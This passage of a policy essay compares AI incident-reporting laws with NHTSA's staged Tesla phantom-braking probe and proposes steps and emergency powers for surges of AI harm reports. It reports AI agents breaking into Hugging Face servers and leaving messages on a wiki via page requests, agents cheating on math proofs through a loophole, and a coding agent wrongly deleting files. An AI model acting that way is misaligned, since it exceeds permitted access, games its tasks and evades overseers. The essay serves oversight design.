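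The public channels are weaker than they look. In both states, the responsible office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. California already has an online portal (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*), but anyone who uses it must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which the customer with the missing photographs could not do. The public will also learn little from what companies submit. Even the copies that lawmakers receive may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

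A surge of complaints does not trigger a duty under any of these laws. Each duty depends on what one company knows about one event, so 306 posts about disobedient agents would not require anyone to report anything unless at least one described a qualifying incident.

### Phantom braking

American road safety law gives officials more options. The regulator, NHTSA, collects complaints from drivers and looks for patterns. If it finds one, it can open a preliminary evaluation and demand data from the manufacturer. If the data suggest a safety defect, it can move to an engineering analysis, with its own tests and inspections. It can then seek a recall, and order one if the manufacturer refuses. Each stage costs more and requires stronger evidence than the one before.

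In late 2021, Tesla drivers began to complain that their cars braked on open highways for no visible reason. In a typical complaint, a car with driver assistance on slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it. The Washington Post reported on the complaints in February 2022 (Electrek, 2022), and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February. The counts in the table come from NHTSA's letter to Tesla in May 2022 and from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case.

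| Period | New complaints to NHTSA | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 99 | At most 1.6 in November and December |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 4.6 |
| 17 February to 4 May 2022 | 444 | 5.8 |
| 5 May 2022 to 29 June 2026 | 424 | 0.3 |

Complaints were already rising before the Post's story, but a related recall had already been in the news. It's also unclear whether the investigation itself drew more complaints. The FPS Review's *NHTSA Receives over 750 Complaints of Teslas Braking for No Reason* put the total when the investigation opened at 354, while the closing document puts it at 314. With the higher figure, the daily rate would have been 5.4 before the opening and 5.2 after it, so there would have been no rise.

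NHTSA concluded that complaints coincided with the recall, the opening of the investigation and media stories. But it also found that some of Tesla's data matched a real change in the cars. In mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar and began to rely on cameras alone. Publicity and this change therefore probably both contributed to the surge.

In its letter of 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) demanded much of the evidence that is missing from most waves of reports about AI. An AI regulator could adapt its list of demands.

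| What NHTSA demanded from Tesla | Equivalent for the imaginary coding agent |
|---|---|
| Each car's mileage, and its mileage with the system switched on | Weekly sessions, and how many of them let the agent delete files |
| The software and hardware versions in each car, with dates | The model and product versions in use, with dates |
| All complaints, field reports, damage claims and lawsuits | All support tickets, claims and lawsuits |
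| Speed, deceleration, logs and any video for each event | The conversation and the commands that the agent ran |
| The search methods Tesla used to find these records | The search methods the company used |
| Internal tests and assessments of the problem | Internal tests and assessments of wrongful deletions |
| Past changes to the system, and any planned for the next 120 days | Past and planned changes to the model, its instructions and its permissions |

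Tesla faced fines of up to $24,423 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $115 million, if it failed to answer fully. The mileage with the system switched on is the denominator needed to calculate a rate per mile, although the closing document does not give that rate.

Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many as NHTSA. With duplicates merged, the two sets totaled 25,900, which suggests that Tesla already knew about more than 1,000 of the 1,182 events that drivers had reported to the government. The document also lists 3,547 individual cars. If that figure covers all the reports, there were about seven per car.

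NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. It had found no collisions or injuries, and the cars had stayed in their lanes. Tesla had also released software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce the braking. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline could mean that the updates worked or that drivers had stopped reporting. NHTSA added that it had not ruled out a defect by closing the case.

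The staged approach avoided a recall of 695,000 cars over something that frightened drivers but apparently hurt nobody. But the preliminary stage lasted more than four years, and NHTSA did not ask Tesla to update its answers until July 2024, in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024). Cases with clear harm can move faster. NHTSA's investigation of Teslas that hit stationary emergency vehicles while on Autopilot went from a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 to an engineering analysis in June 2022, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

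### Who reports, and under what conditions

Tesla is typical in having received many more complaints than regulators did. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European poll of consumers who had reported faulty products. Of these, 81 per cent had told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. A regulator that relies only on complaints sent to it will miss most of the problems users know about.

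One framework describes a reporting system by seven features: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The goal affects most of the others. Few systems are good at both learning from mistakes and holding companies to account, because learning requires people to admit mistakes and accountability may mean punishing them for it.

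Regulators miss fewer cases of severe harm when reporting is compulsory. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's main database come from manufacturers, which are legally required to send them. But companies can exploit gaps in the rules. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

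A company with good logs should raise few false alarms, but strict rules could lead it to report defensively. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and the law sets no penalty for a good-faith report that turns out not to qualify. Suppose a report costs $20,000 in staff and legal time. If the company expects the full fine for every omission, it would save money on average by reporting any event with more than a 2 per cent chance of qualifying, and 49 in 50 reports of events near that cut-off would be needless. If it expects the state to discover only one omission in ten, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. Companies also have reasons to underreport, such as fear that plaintiffs will obtain their written accounts of harm.

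Defensive reporting is unlikely to overwhelm California while most of the state's reporting triggers require death or injury. It is a bigger risk under New York's 72-hour rule, and would become a serious one if lawmakers extended that rule to minor incidents. Requiring a short first notice, followed by a fuller report, would limit the burden. Both states let developers amend their reports, and Wei and Heim suggest a phased approach for severe incidents. An office could then publish the share of first notices that turned out to be reportable incidents, to show whether companies were over-reporting.

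Voluntary systems are better at collecting near misses. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of the safety incidents that staff reported had harmed nobody, and less than 1 per cent had caused major harm. America's voluntary system for aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot, with some exceptions, use the reports to punish anyone. The same design failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies took part. A voluntary system will therefore miss many incidents if companies distrust it or see no benefit in joining. It will also tend to receive more mistaken reports, since people can report a mere suspicion, but these do little harm if the reports are used only for investigation and teaching.

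Anonymity can be part of either kind of system. It reduces misses by protecting people who fear for their jobs, but it makes false alarms harder to resolve because nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question. A confidential system, in which investigators know the reporter's name but keep it secret, avoids much of this problem. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who manage critical safety risks an anonymous channel inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company has done. It also protects those employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the law covers only harms above a very high threshold and that it is unclear what will happen after someone makes a report.

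### What to do first

Suppose monthly reports about the coding agent double from 100 to 200, and a regulator must respond without knowing why. The most urgent step is to order the company to preserve its logs. If it normally deletes them after 30 days, a regulator who waits two months will lose the evidence from the start of the surge. The order should also cover old versions of the model and its instructions, because investigators may need to rerun an incident. Preservation costs little and harms nobody if it turns out that incidents didn't rise, although the company will have to protect the private conversations it keeps.

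Officials can start merging duplicates the same day. NHTSA told Tesla to count every report of an incident separately, but also to give the car's identification number and the date and time of each event, so that investigators could match reports of the same event. It also helps to record both the number of reports and the number of incidents, since a growing gap between the two suggests that people are repeating one another.

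The next task is to check 30 reports chosen at random and the ten most alarming. If false reports caused the surge, as in one of the earlier examples, only 80 of the 200 reports are true, so the random sample would contain about 12 true ones. If the agent had become more dangerous, about 27 of the 30 would be true. The ten most alarming reports aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all reports that are true, but they are the most likely to reveal a severe harm that needs attention now. Checking only those ten would give too much influence to whoever writes the most dramatic post.

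Investigators will then need the company's records to settle the doubtful cases, and its usage figures to calculate a rate. They should also ask for a random sample of sessions, since only that can show whether the agent has become more dangerous or users have become more watchful. To limit the loss of privacy, the company could search the sample under an outside auditor's supervision and hand over the results without the conversations.

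Meanwhile, the regulator should publish what it knows and grade how well the evidence supports each claim. It might announce that 200 reports describe 150 incidents, that it has used logs to confirm 12 of a random sample of 30, and that the cause is still unknown. Analysts should then separate the reports that came before the announcement from later ones, which it may have prompted.

Finally, the regulator should say in advance what would make it take stronger action. If the sampled failure rate has doubled, it could require the agent to ask permission before every deletion, and if logs confirm that the agent has destroyed a hospital's records, it could suspend all deletions. It should also set a date by which it will escalate, close the case or explain the delay. Officials should write these conditions down before the results arrive, because they are then harder to bend under pressure from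 frightened users or the company.

Parts of this sequence already have a legal basis, but as a procedure for AI surges it is a proposal.

| Step | Road safety | AI, in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | NHTSA can demand the records a manufacturer holds | Mostly a proposal, though the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months |
| Merge duplicates | Needs no special power | Needs no special power |
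| Check random and alarming reports | NHTSA can investigate complaints as it sees fit | Officials may do this with public reports, but no law requires it |
| Demand usage figures and records | Legal power, with daily fines | The AI Office can request information from makers of general-purpose models, while SB 53 and New York's reporting rules contain no such express power |
| Publish findings with a grade | NHTSA publishes letters and findings, without grades | A proposal, since the two states' laws provide only for annual summaries |
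| Escalate on stated conditions | The stages exist, but NHTSA decides case by case when to move on | A proposal |

### Emergency powers

The Loss of Control Observatory wants governments to have emergency powers to deal with AI systems that escape control. The Hugging Face break-in shows why ordinary reporting deadlines may be too long. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers within two weeks of OpenAI's internal alert on 27 June 2026. Even if the alert had started California's 15-day period, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 30 June, early enough for someone to intervene.

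But an official who received a notice on 30 June would also have had to recognise that the alert was serious, which OpenAI's own staff had not done. A power to stop a test is of little use unless the government has people who can judge such an alert.

Acting on a false wave could do great harm. When politicians called for the New Jersey drones to be shot down, many of the reported objects were aircraft with people on board. Suspending a software product is much less drastic, but it still disrupts customers' work. The coding agent's customers run 10 million sessions a month, so a three-day suspension would stop about a million of them. It would prevent 100 wrongful deletions at the ordinary failure rate, or 225 if the rate had really risen to 225 per million. Customers would lose between about 4,400 and 10,000 sessions for each deletion avoided. Requiring the agent to ask before it deletes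 anything would probably prevent many of the same deletions with far less disruption.

The case for emergency powers is strongest when records show that a specific, dangerous event is still under way, and weak when the only evidence is a rising number of reports. A law could require evidence from a log, a victim's systems or a direct inspection before officials can order a shutdown. It could also limit them to the narrowest measure that would work and make each order expire after a few days unless new evidence supported it. These limits would sometimes delay action against a real danger, especially if a company withheld its logs. Refusing to hand over logs could itself justify a short suspension, as long as the company had been told this in advance.

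### A hotline for AI agents

Other agents in the same test could have reported the OpenAI agents' message board, although nobody outside the company could have. Two hotlines for AI agents to report one another opened in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, built one of them. He was also one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

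*Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, explains how the two hotlines work. Agents in a restricted test environment can often do nothing on the internet except request a web page. Greenblatt's hotline lets an agent write its report into the address of the page it requests, so the request delivers the report. The other hotline is for agents that have full internet access and can file a report with a one-line command. It also accepts reports from people, and whoever files a report can mark it for publication.

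Сизов describes no procedure at either hotline for checking whether a report is true or who sent it. Anyone can type an address into a browser, so the way a report arrives can't prove that an agent wrote it. Investigators would face the same uncertainty as on Moltbook, where people could pose as agents. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by giving each test agent a secret code to include in its reports, then checking the codes against their logs.

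Some encouraging evidence suggests that agents will report real misconduct. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. After one found a loophole, cheating spread, and the group "solved" 34 extremely hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents resisted by checking the fake proofs, warning the others and complaining to the organisers, and they eventually outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. Some reported the cheating through a tool meant for software faults. To learn about false alarms, researchers would also need to count how often agents accuse others in groups where nobody has cheated.

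Agents have also begun to contact people without a hotline prompting them. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls two such messages "vaguely coherent". One sender said it was a Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, a task that may have influenced what it wrote. The same warning from 50 copies of one model could provide little more evidence than one report.

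Letting test agents reach a hotline carries a risk. In an earlier incident, agents used the same kind of page request to leave messages on a wiki, so a company that gives its agents access to a hotline needs to make sure they can't reach anything else that way. But even a weak report can justify a quick search of the logs, and the search is easy if the agent gives the time and the command it saw. California's and New York's official channels are open only to developers and members of the public, so a person would have to pass on an agent's warning.
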